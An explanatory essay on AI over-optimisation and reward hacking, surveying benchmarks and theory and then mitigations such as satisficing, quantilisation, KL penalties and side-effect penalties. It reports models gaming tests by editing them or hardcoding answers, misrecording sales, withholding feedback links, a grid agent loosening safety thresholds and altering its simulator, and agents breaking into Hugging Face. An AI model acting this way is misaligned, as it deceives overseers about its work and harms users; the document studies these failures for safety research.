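The geometric account from Karwowski and colleagues helps to explain why trouble tends to come late. The ten-hour example can illustrate it with one change. Suppose the agent has spent two hours on speed and four on security, with four hours unused. The measure is simply the number of hours spent on speed, and each hour on security is worth two on speed:

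| Hours on speed | Hours on security | Measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

While the agent has spare hours, it can raise the measure without giving anything up. At six hours it reaches the limit, and every further hour spent on speed has to come from security. The true value then starts to fall, even though the measure and the owner's wishes have not changed and each hour is as productive as before.

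A realistic problem has many limits. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if a system always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls each time the system meets a new limit. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0.71. The system changes direction at each limit, and each turn may lead it away from the true goal, so the risk grows with pressure. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true goal reduces this risk. In their experiments, performance on the true goal also fell less for agents that gave less weight to the distant future.

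### Coding agents that keep searching

Curves for reward models may not carry over to agents that write software against a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming jobs, from a reader for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether those features worked together, as the written specification required. In a database job, for instance, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query.

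Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. As agents took more steps to improve their programs, the typical gap stayed above zero, and the worst tenth of cases often got worse. One agent had its largest gap when it kept the version with the best visible score, as the Shopify loop did, but another had a smaller gap with this method than with a more elaborate search.

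Pressure doesn't have a uniform effect here. Extra steps sometimes lead an agent to a better design and sometimes to a better way to fit the tests. The visible score was close to its maximum in nearly all cases, so the owner could not use it to tell which had happened.

### A theorem about very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed target based only on outcomes. They compare a robot with random controls, which falls over and does no good and little harm, to a very capable robot pursuing a random target. The second robot rearranges the world to suit its target, which would probably be much worse. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes.

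In the simplest version of their theorem, each possible outcome is safe with probability *p* and attainable with probability *a*, independently of everything else. The agent knows which outcomes are attainable and brings about the one that its target ranks highest. If the result is to be safe with probability at least *v*, where *v* is greater than *p*, the target must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

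$$I \ \ge\ \frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the amount of information needed to pick one outcome that is probably safe. The factor 1/*a* arises because the designer fixes the target before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. If all outcomes are sorted into 1/*a* groups, only one of which will be attainable, the target must rank a probably safe outcome at the top of every group. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the amounts needed for each group add up.

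Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the designer wants safety 99% of the time. The bracketed term is then 9.8 bits, and the total is about 10 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes. That is easy to store, but a person's choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so conveying it that way would take at least 10 billion choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the target might have to provide for millions or billions of outcomes.

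### The assumptions about the agent and its world

The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment fully and finds the exact maximum of its target. No real agent does either, and the theorem doesn't show what happens as an agent gets closer to that ideal. The theorem also assumes that the target never changes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent that kept learning what people want, by asking them or watching their reactions, might need much less information at the start.

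Today's language models also fit the description poorly because developers usually train them for a limited time and then stop adjusting them. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a system isn't explicitly optimising any target when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. This narrows their claim that the results apply to any objective that current development methods produce, because the finished model may not pursue the objective its developer produced.

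The theorem's strongest assumption about the world is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. In reality, someone who learns that a blackout in one town is bad can infer that a blackout in the next town is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same value and different clusters are still unrelated. They argue that the requirement stays enormous because a cluster is no more attainable than any single outcome in it.

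That argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all out of reach. Take a cluster of 10 billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, there is a 99.995% chance that the agent can reach at least one of them. The factor 1/*a* then drops from a billion to almost 1, and the requirement becomes trivial. The truth presumably lies between these cases. "The power stays on" describes a vast number of possible histories, and it would be surprising if an agent had only a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching even one of them.

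The theorem therefore states precisely what would have to be true for capability alone to make a target dangerous, but it gives little reason to think those conditions hold for a particular system. Its most useful lesson is probably that repairing a target one flaw at a time isn't enough. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that runs an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can forbid both tricks after seeing them, but that doesn't help with tricks nobody has seen yet.

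### The Goldilocks result

A companion theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that an imperfect target can still be useful. The agent starts from an even mixture of the behaviours that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then maximises *λ* times its expected proxy score, minus its KL divergence from that mixture. For any positive amount of information, some target containing no more than that amount, combined with some positive *λ*, lets the agent do better than the starting mixture. This requires only that some of the starting behaviours are sometimes better than others.

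This is easy to believe for a small *λ*. The agent only shifts some weight between default behaviours that are harmless on average, and even a crude hint can be enough to identify which of them is slightly better. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right *λ*. It shows only that a suitable target exists, and the designer's target may not be one.

*λ* controls how far the agent may depart from its defaults. Marklund and colleagues present this restriction as a limit on capability, but the restricted agent knows as much about its environment as the unrestricted one. For the shop owner, the equivalent would be running the same agent for fewer rounds of the loop. The Goldilocks result is therefore consistent with the reward-model curves on the effect of pressure, but it doesn't show what happens when a more knowledgeable agent works under the same restriction.

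### Comparing weaker and stronger models

Researchers who compare real models have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different things. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told models to follow the description, so any model that passed must have cheated.

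More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer in the study, cheated successfully on 76% of one set of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects. But the newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The study also counted only successful cheating, so a weak model that tried to fool a test and failed got the same score as an honest one. Some of the trend may therefore reflect greater skill at cheating rather than greater willingness to cheat.

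*SpecBench*, by contrast, found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores in stronger models, which did better on the hidden tests even though nearly all the models had similar visible scores. Every task has an honest solution, and a stronger model is more likely to find it. But the gap also includes ordinary failure. An agent that builds each feature in good faith but can't make them work together gets a large gap, as did one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, so their result is better evidence that stronger models are better engineers than that they are more honest.

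A third design compares the same model before and after training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which cheating takes little skill. In one, a customer-service model can protect its average rating by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In another, it can reach a sales quota by recording sales that don't qualify. They tested four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair was trained from the first using reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model cheated more often in every pair, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere.

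This comes closest to a controlled experiment, but it can't separate pressure from capability because the training raised both. The untrained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trained models had been rewarded for similar cheating earlier or had picked up a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely. The researchers also let models reason for longer without further training. Every model cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was small, and the margins of error overlapped for three of the six. The two Claude models whose reasoning could be switched off cheated at least as much without it.

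These results are compatible. A stronger model has less need to cheat because it can do more tasks honestly, but it also succeeds more often when it does try to cheat. Which effect is larger depends on whether the test has an honest solution. How much a model cheats also depends a good deal on how its company trains it. In the eight settings, Grok 4 cheated most and the Claude models least, although all were among the leading models of their time.

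The wording of the request can matter more than the choice of model. On one set of impossible problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and report any faulty test. On harder tasks from real software projects, it cheated 54% of the time under similarly strict instructions. When Zhong and colleagues gave it a phrase that would end the task and call for a human, the rate fell to 9%. The same option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

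Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2025. Companies can also train later models on public tests, so a falling score may partly reflect familiarity with the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) keeps some of its grading code and test data behind an access agreement so that the benchmark stays useful for longer. The more recent CheatBench doesn't resolve this, since even its lowest rate, Astra's, was high.

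### How often, how badly and on what tasks

How often a model cheats depends on both its tendency to cheat and the difficulty of its tasks. Suppose an agent cheats on 2% of the jobs it can do honestly and 40% of those it can't. If 20 of its owner's 100 jobs are too hard for it, it cheats on about 10 of the 100. If a stronger agent with the same habits can do all but 5 of those jobs honestly, it cheats on about 4. But if the owner responds by giving it harder work, so that 40 jobs in 100 are too hard, it cheats on about 17. The new agent therefore looks safer than the old one on a fixed benchmark, even though it cheats more in actual use.

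Some evidence suggests that agents cheat more when honest work fails. Allowing several attempts, with feedback on each failure, raised the average cheating rate in *ImpossibleBench* from 33% to 38%. In *SpecBench*, the gap between visible and hidden test pass rates in the worst tenth of cases grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for jobs under 10,000 lines. For jobs over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, because an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a long program isn't always a difficult one.

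None of these studies measures how much damage a real cheat would do, which can rise even as cheating becomes less common. If an agent cheats a tenth as often but does fifty times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed considerable skill, and a weaker model with the same inclinations would have failed. Capability most plausibly makes over-optimisation worse by increasing the harm that an uncommon failure can do, but benchmarks that count cheats can't confirm or rule that out.

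### Failures without a consistent aim

The catastrophe theorem assumes an agent that consistently pursues the wrong target. Anthropic's 2026 "hot mess" study suggests instead that failures on long tasks become incoherent. On this view, an agent that has worked on the shop for a week is more likely to lose track of what it was doing and break something at random than to sacrifice everything else for a faster load time.

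The distinction has an exact form. If *x* is the result of a run and *x*\* is the right result, the average squared error over many runs is

$$E\left[(x-x^*)^2\right] = \left(E[x]-x^*\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

The first term is the systematic part, which comes from always missing in the same direction, and the second is scatter. The agent's failures are systematic if it deletes the payment check in all ten runs, and mostly scatter if it damages something different in each one.

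Random error shouldn't automatically dominate in long tasks. Suppose each step adds a small push *b* in a consistent direction and an independent random error with standard deviation *s*. After *N* steps, the expected squared error has a systematic part, *N*²*b*², and a random part, *Ns*². Even if *b* is only a tenth of *s*, the systematic part equals the random part after 100 steps and is ten times as large after 1,000. If real failures become less coherent as tasks get longer, the errors can't be adding up this simply. Perhaps an early mistake sends each run in a different direction.

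Both kinds of failure appear in the coding results. Features that work separately but don't share information suggest an agent with no overall plan, while a program that stores the answers to the visible tests suggests an agent focused on a single goal. On one set of *ImpossibleBench* tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, but these still ended with a passing score, so the variety doesn't show that the models had no aim.

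An agent's incoherence also gives less protection when a selection process picks among its results. Keeping the fastest of a hundred pages can still mean keeping one with an unprotected payment form, even if the agent never consistently aimed to produce such a page. Reinforcing high-scoring runs has much the same effect.

### Better understanding of what people want

More optimistically, capability may help because stronger models are better at working out what a request means. Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason for the smaller gaps in *SpecBench*. It would also explain why strict instructions almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems, since a model has to understand an instruction to follow it. But it doesn't easily explain the 54% cheating rate on harder tasks, because the instructions there also said what to do with a faulty test. Nor does it easily explain OpenAI's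 finding that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often than its predecessor.

The three views make different predictions:

| View | As models become more capable | If one task is run many times | If the request is made clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pursuit of the wrong target | Failures do more harm | The same failure recurs | Little changes unless the target changes too |
| Incoherence | Long tasks go wrong like accidents | The failures differ | The scatter largely remains |
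| Better reading of intent | Failures become rarer | Failures cluster where the request is ambiguous | Most failures disappear |

Each view can be right about different tasks. The strict instructions worked almost perfectly on short, self-contained problems, as the third view predicts, but much less well on large software projects. The weaker result is a problem for the expectation that better understanding will be enough by itself, because large projects are where people most want to use capable agents and where a reviewer is least likely to notice what has gone wrong.

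## Ways to make a system optimise less hard

If a better understanding of people's wishes isn't enough, developers can also limit how hard a system optimises. *Mild optimisation* means pursuing a goal well enough without trying to maximise it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of asking a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, rather than working on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score or filling galaxies with pink cars.

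Mild optimisation differs from low impact, which means changing little beyond what the task requires. A system can still optimise hard for low impact, searching for strange ways to reduce its impact by one more tiny amount. If the measure of impact has a subtle flaw, that search is likely to find it. Arbital therefore recommends combining the two, so that the system keeps its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it further.

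### Stopping at a good-enough result

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that reaches a set level. The shop owner could write a script that stops her agent's loop when a page loads in under 2.5 seconds. In an earlier example, 1% of the agent's pages lacked the payment check and always loaded fastest, so keeping the fastest of a hundred gave her an unprotected form 63% of the time. Suppose 20% of the other pages also meet her target. If she accepts the first page that does, the chance of an unprotected form falls to about 5%, which is still five times the agent's ordinary rate. The rule guarantees only that a page is fast enough, and pages without the payment check are more likely to be.

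Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises an objection about agents that can rewrite themselves. His satisficer aims for an expected nine paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, *U*, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

$$E[U \mid \text{a maximiser acts}] \ \ge\ E[U \mid \text{a satisficer acts}]$$

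The satisficing rule therefore allows a system to reach its target by becoming a maximiser, which may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

Several readers correctly replied that an agent already at its target gains nothing from becoming a maximiser. Such an agent is indifferent to the change and might still make it, but the word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for that case. One reader used the example of a game show to explain why an agent below its target can have a reason to change. A contestant with a target of nine paperclips has an even chance of winning eight or being offered nine, and if she refuses the nine, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 on entering, but as a maximiser she would refuse it and expect 9, which meets her target. Another reader pointed out that an agent choosing whole plans in advance could plan to refuse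 the nine without rewriting itself.

Another approach is to cap the utility function itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. This avoids a flaw in Armstrong's satisficer, which would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected number is ten. An agent with capped utility would much rather make nine. But as Armstrong says, this agent is still a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. It prefers a 99.99% chance of success to 99.9%, so the argument from residual doubt applies again.

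Even an agent that can't edit its own code could build a maximiser to do the job. In the shop, though, the script decides when to stop, and the agent can't change that rule without access to the script. The owner could also set several targets, such as adequate speed, readable code and an intact payment check. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the more targets an agent must meet, the harder it is to meet them all while ruining something the list omits. Armstrong replied that the targets can all be combined into one. This is true but doesn't refute the suggestion, because the combined target still includes more of what the owner wants.

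### Drawing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

A satisficing rule doesn't specify which acceptable option to take. Jessica Taylor's *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formal version of satisficing, adds a way to choose. The developer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, *P*, such as how likely a human is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction in proportion to *P*. At *q* = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

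Let *h*(*a*) be the hidden harm of action *a*, which the score leaves out and which is never negative. The actions that the agent keeps have a total probability of *q* under *P*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by *q*, and it gives every other action a probability of 0. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *Q* is the agent's new distribution, then

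$$E_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,h(a) = \frac{E_P[h]}{q}$$

Suppose human developers who speed up a page leave the payment form unprotected one time in a thousand. If an unprotected form counts as a harm of 1, their average harm is 0.001. An agent that draws from the top 1% of their actions has *q* = 0.01, so its expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which means leaving the form unprotected one time in ten. It reaches this limit only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%. The limit holds however badly the score reflects what the owner wants. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

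A developer choosing *q* has to weigh a better score against greater possible harm. *When to use quantilization* does this by subtracting the largest possible expected harm from the expected score. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hidden harm averages 0.001 in the same units but can be any size.

| Fraction kept, *q* | Average score | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
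|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is best when *q* is about 0.003, but the score improves steadily down the table. *Embedded Agency* warns that a developer who keeps adjusting *q* by looking only at the score may see no sign of trouble before a sudden failure.

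Unlike reinforcement learning, keeping the best of *n* attempts has a built-in limit similar to a quantiliser's. A page can win only if the agent produces it at least once, so no page becomes more than *n* times as likely as it is in a single attempt. The best of 100 therefore has the same limit on harm as *q* = 0.01, with a slightly lower average score of 2.5. An owner who keeps the fastest of a hundred pages is close to running a quantiliser, with the agent's ordinary output as her trusted distribution.

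Quantilisation also partly addresses Armstrong's objection that building a maximiser is often a good way to satisfice. Human developers almost never respond to a slow page by building a maximiser, so the trusted distribution gives that action a tiny probability, which the agent can raise by no more than a factor of 1/*q*.

### What the trusted distribution has to contain

The owner can trust a distribution of actions without trusting every action in it. *Embedded Agency* compares such a distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very probably fine. The essay then raises the questions of where such distributions come from and how to estimate their average harm. The owner might use records of edits by good developers as the distribution, or a language model trained to imitate those developers. To be 95% confident that fewer than one edit in a thousand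 is harmful, she would need to check about 3,000 edits and find none harmful. Even then, the check would miss a weakness that nobody exploits for a year.

The guarantee also depends on what kind of hidden effects the actions have. *When to use quantilization* works through the possibilities:

| Hidden effects of an action | What gives the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never good, but possibly very bad | Quantilising, or imitating if the score adds too little |
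| Possibly very good, but with limited harm | Taking the top-scoring action, or imitating |
| Possibly very good or very bad | Imitating |

In the last case, ordinary actions may do serious hidden harm that equally large hidden benefits cancel out. An agent that selects actions by score could keep the harm and lose the benefits. The post defends the quantiliser's assumption for some tasks because a person may forget to list certain failures when specifying a target but is unlikely to commit them often. It leaves open whether any important real task meets all the conditions.

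A distribution based on human behaviour also limits what the agent can achieve. If a cure for a disease requires a step that researchers would take one time in a billion, the agent needs a *q* of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding it, and a *q* that small makes the bound on harm useless. Widening the distribution to include every possible action would remove the protection that comes from human habits. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses quantilisers of this kind, which draw from a uniform distribution, along with other decision rules.

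### Many choices in a row

The bound can weaken with each edit an agent makes. Suppose a page has two safeguards, either of which is enough to protect customers. Human developers remove each one 1% of the time, independently, so they remove both once in 10,000 jobs. An agent quantilises each edit separately with *q* = 0.1, and removing a safeguard always ranks among the fastest options. The agent then removes each safeguard 10% of the time and both 1% of the time. That is 100 times the human rate, whereas the limit for a single edit is 10 times. Over *n* edits, the limit is 1/*qⁿ* times the human level of harm, so even with *q* = 0.5, ten edits allow more than a thousand times as much harm.

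The problem disappears if the harms from separate edits add together. Total harm is then at most 1/*q* times the total for human developers, however many edits there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilisation to processes with many steps, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the right behaviour. The assumption fails when two safeguards back each other up. The agent could instead quantilise whole plans, which restores the original bound but requires a trusted distribution of complete jobs.

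### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers of language models already use a related method, the KL penalty, which makes training maximise

$$E[r] - c \cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

where *r* is the reward and *c* is the strength of the penalty. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of every output by *e*^(*r*/*c*) and rescales the total to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as an approximate Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

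Suppose 1% of the starting model's pages lack the payment check, and those pages score two points higher than the rest. Their share rises to 7% at *c* = 1, 36% at *c* = 0.5 and 97% at *c* = 0.25. A strong penalty therefore preserves the starting model's good behaviour, but it holds back useful improvements just as firmly, because the same calculation applies to any page that scores two points higher. The penalty also doesn't give the bound that a quantiliser does, because *e*^(*r*/*c*) has no upper limit if the reward has none, which is how the heavy-tailed errors studied by Kwa and colleagues defeat the penalty.

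Early stopping limits the same movement by ending training after a set distance or number of steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a penalty, which acts throughout training, did no better. At any given KL divergence, models trained with and without a penalty had the same gold score, the paper's stand-in for true quality. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping would have done, but did not raise the highest score that could be reached. Models trained with the penalty also had higher *proxy* scores at the same KL divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. According to the paper, this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

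A penalty may not help because it doesn't change the target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because the model is still maximising the same faulty reward within a smaller region. Some large training runs now omit the penalty, mainly for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. Without the penalty, the safety of any departure from the starting model depends on the quality of the reward, although the Goldilocks result implies that a small enough departure can be useful even with a poor reward.

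A developer also needs some measure besides the proxy to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after actual quality has peaked. The owner could have a person inspect a few pages after every tenth round and stop when the pages get worse. If she runs many loops and keeps the one the inspector likes best, she starts selecting for the inspector's mistakes as well.

### Keeping the reward accurate

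Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose steering training towards outputs whose reward is accurate. They argue that a hack often sits on a narrow peak, where a slight change to the output would sharply reduce its score. For example, a wrong answer may score well because its odd formatting happens to confuse an AI judge. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient. The gradient's length measures how steeply the average reward changes with the model's parameters, so the penalty makes training favour broad, flat peaks.

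They tested it on small Qwen models against a KL penalty and against no safeguard. The chat column shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat reference answers. The mathematics columns show the share of answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right.

| Safeguard | Chat | Mathematics, fixed rule as reward | Mathematics, AI judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
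| None | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, training against the AI judge went badly wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues saw models produce extra brackets and made-up formatting tags to fool it. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage. Where a fixed rule supplied the reward, the penalty did not help this model, and it lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 44%. How much a penalty helps therefore depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward.

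The chat result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about early stopping, because the penalty helped even though every chat run stopped early. Different training settings might explain this, given the caution in the earlier paper.

The moving penalty in another of their experiments is harder to explain as early stopping. They periodically reset the reference model to the current one, so the penalty discouraged sudden change rather than distance from the starting model. One small model's win rate on summaries rose from 62% with a fixed penalty to 78% with the moving one, and no weaker fixed penalty matched that. A larger model from another family showed no gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had reported a similar result in 2022. Its training algorithm limited movement away from a recent model, and this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an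 explicit penalty for distance from the starting model. The paper had no explanation for this difference.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation may favour an optimum that is flat but wrong. In the shop example, deleting the payment check saves 200 milliseconds whether or not the agent also changes a font or moves a button. Gradient regularisation would probably miss this harmful edit, because it targets gains that small changes would undo.

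Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Such a group is an *ensemble*. Developers may use its average score, its lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -b \,\log E\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$$

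The average is over the reward models, and a smaller *b* makes the rule more cautious. Suppose four reward models all give one page a 3, and give a second page 6, 6, 6 and −2. The second page has the higher average, at 4. With *b* = 10, its adjusted score is 3.3, which is still higher than the first page's 3. With *b* = 1, its adjusted score falls to −0.6, so the first page ranks higher. As *b* approaches 0, the second page's adjusted score approaches its lowest individual score, −2.

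*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) aims for similar caution with a single reward model by penalising outputs whose internal features lie in directions that the starting model's outputs seldom covered. Both methods help only where uncertainty is detectable. If the owner trains four reward models on screenshots, all four will miss the deleted payment check, and their scores may agree perfectly.

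Developers can also collect fresh judgements on the trained model's own outputs and use them to train a new reward model. Under the reinforcement-learning formula given earlier, splitting the same distance into *k* such rounds adds *βd* log *k* to the gold score. If the formula held for any number of rounds, four rounds would make the gold score peak four times as high, at four times the distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which derives the formula, predicts that it will fail beyond some number of rounds. New judgements also won't reduce the ordinary noise in each round.

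### Penalties for side effects

Side-effect penalties address a gap in these methods, none of which specifies what an agent should protect when the owner's target leaves something out. *Relative reachability*, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Alex Turner and colleagues, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and penalises any change in its ability to achieve them.

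Suppose the shop's original photographs are slowing down its server. The agent can move them to an archive, delete them permanently, or copy an administrator's password and then move them. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only two possibilities, putting the originals back and changing the server's settings. The agent scores 1 for each one it can bring about and 0 for each one it can't. Relative reachability averages the losses in these scores, and attainable utility preservation averages changes in either direction.

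| Action | Can restore originals | Can change settings | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy password, archive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both penalties are lower for archiving the photographs than for deleting them, though nobody told the agent that they matter. Only attainable utility preservation adds a penalty for the password, because it also counts gains in the agent's power. The agent will choose the archive if it subtracts the penalty from its score with a large enough weight. Neither method guarantees this with a small weight, because the agent will still delete the photographs if that cuts load time enough.

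These penalties depend on which options are lost or gained, and that only partly matches what the owner values. The agent is penalised for permanently deleting an abandoned advertising script, even though she would be glad to lose it. It may receive almost no penalty for removing the payment check, because a developer can restore the check with one edit. The resulting theft of card details is irreversible, but the penalty includes it only if the agent foresees it.

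Choosing the *baseline*, the state with which the agent compares its effects, is also difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised even for changes that other people make. When the owner updates her prices in the morning, the agent could lower its penalty by restoring yesterday's prices.

Penalising the agent for differences from a world in which it had never acted avoids this, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own success. Suppose the owner asks it to stop the server from crashing at noon. Without the agent, the server would have been down all afternoon. Once the agent has earned its reward for preventing the crash, it can reduce its penalty by taking the server down.

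A third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then has no reason to undo the rescue, because the comparison already includes it. But if the penalty covers only the next step, the agent can schedule a deletion for midnight and wait for it to happen without being penalised for either. To prevent this, the designer has to make the agent predict the later consequences of each action, and the protection depends on how accurate those predictions are. Even with good predictions, the agent has no incentive to cancel a deletion it has already scheduled.

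### An agent that is unsure of its goal

An agent can also treat its target as evidence of what someone wants. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that a designer chose a target because it produced good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. If *w* is a possible true goal, *t* the target she wrote and *M* those situations, Bayes' rule gives

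$$P(w \mid t, M) \propto P(t \mid w, M)\,P(w)$$

The first factor on the right is high if an agent following the target *t* in the situations *M* would do well according to the goal *w*. Suppose the owner first wrote her load-time target for a page of photographs with no payment form. She would have chosen the same target whether her goal gave payment security a large value or none, so the agent can't infer that value from the target. On a page that has a form, the agent therefore remains uncertain about the check, and if it plans cautiously, it will leave the check alone.

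It may also have a reason to ask. Let *V* be the value to the owner of removing the check. If the agent asks, and she answers correctly, it removes the check only when *V* is positive. Its gain from asking, before any cost of the question, is

$$E[\max(V, 0)] - \max(E[V], 0)$$

Ignoring the interruption, the expected value of asking the user first can't be negative. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that removing a check is worth 1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Removing the check has an expected value of −1.1, and leaving it is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.9, because the agent would then remove the check only if doing so was worth 1. The agent should therefore ask if the harm from interrupting the user is less than 0.9. A framework that requires the agent to stop and consult the user has a similar effect, whatever the agent believes.

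The objection is that the agent's model of its uncertainty can be wrong. If it puts the chance that removal is harmful at 0.1%, asking gains it only 0.02 over going ahead. That is less than the 0.05 penalty for asking, so it deletes the check without asking. If it gives no probability to goals that include payment security, no answer from the owner can teach it that she cares about payment security. Inverse reward design builds possible goals from a set of features, so it can't account for a feature that nobody included. The set of possible goals can therefore be incomplete, just as the original target was.

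However, the method doesn't need a complete target. The owner doesn't have to say how much security is worth, or even that she values it, as long as the agent considers that it might matter to her. A language model that has read about payment fraud can supply that possibility more easily than a designer's list could. The agent still has to act on it, and the owner has to know enough to answer. If she doesn't understand what the check does, she may tell the agent to go ahead.

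### Which method addresses which cause

The choice of method depends on why a system would go too far.

| Method | Error in the measure | Omitted considerations | Endless correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Reduces selection for error | Helps only by reducing pressure | Stops it, if the rule stays in force |
| Quantilisation | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, if trusted actions rarely cause it | Makes extreme efforts unlikely |
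| KL penalty, early stopping | Limits how far errors can mislead training | Preserves some good habits | Doesn't stop a finished agent |
| Ensembles, gradient regularisation | Target it directly | Miss what every score omits | No direct effect |
| Side-effect penalties | No direct effect | Target them directly | Discourage drastic steps |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Allows for it | Prompts questions about those the agent can imagine | Needs a cost for each question |

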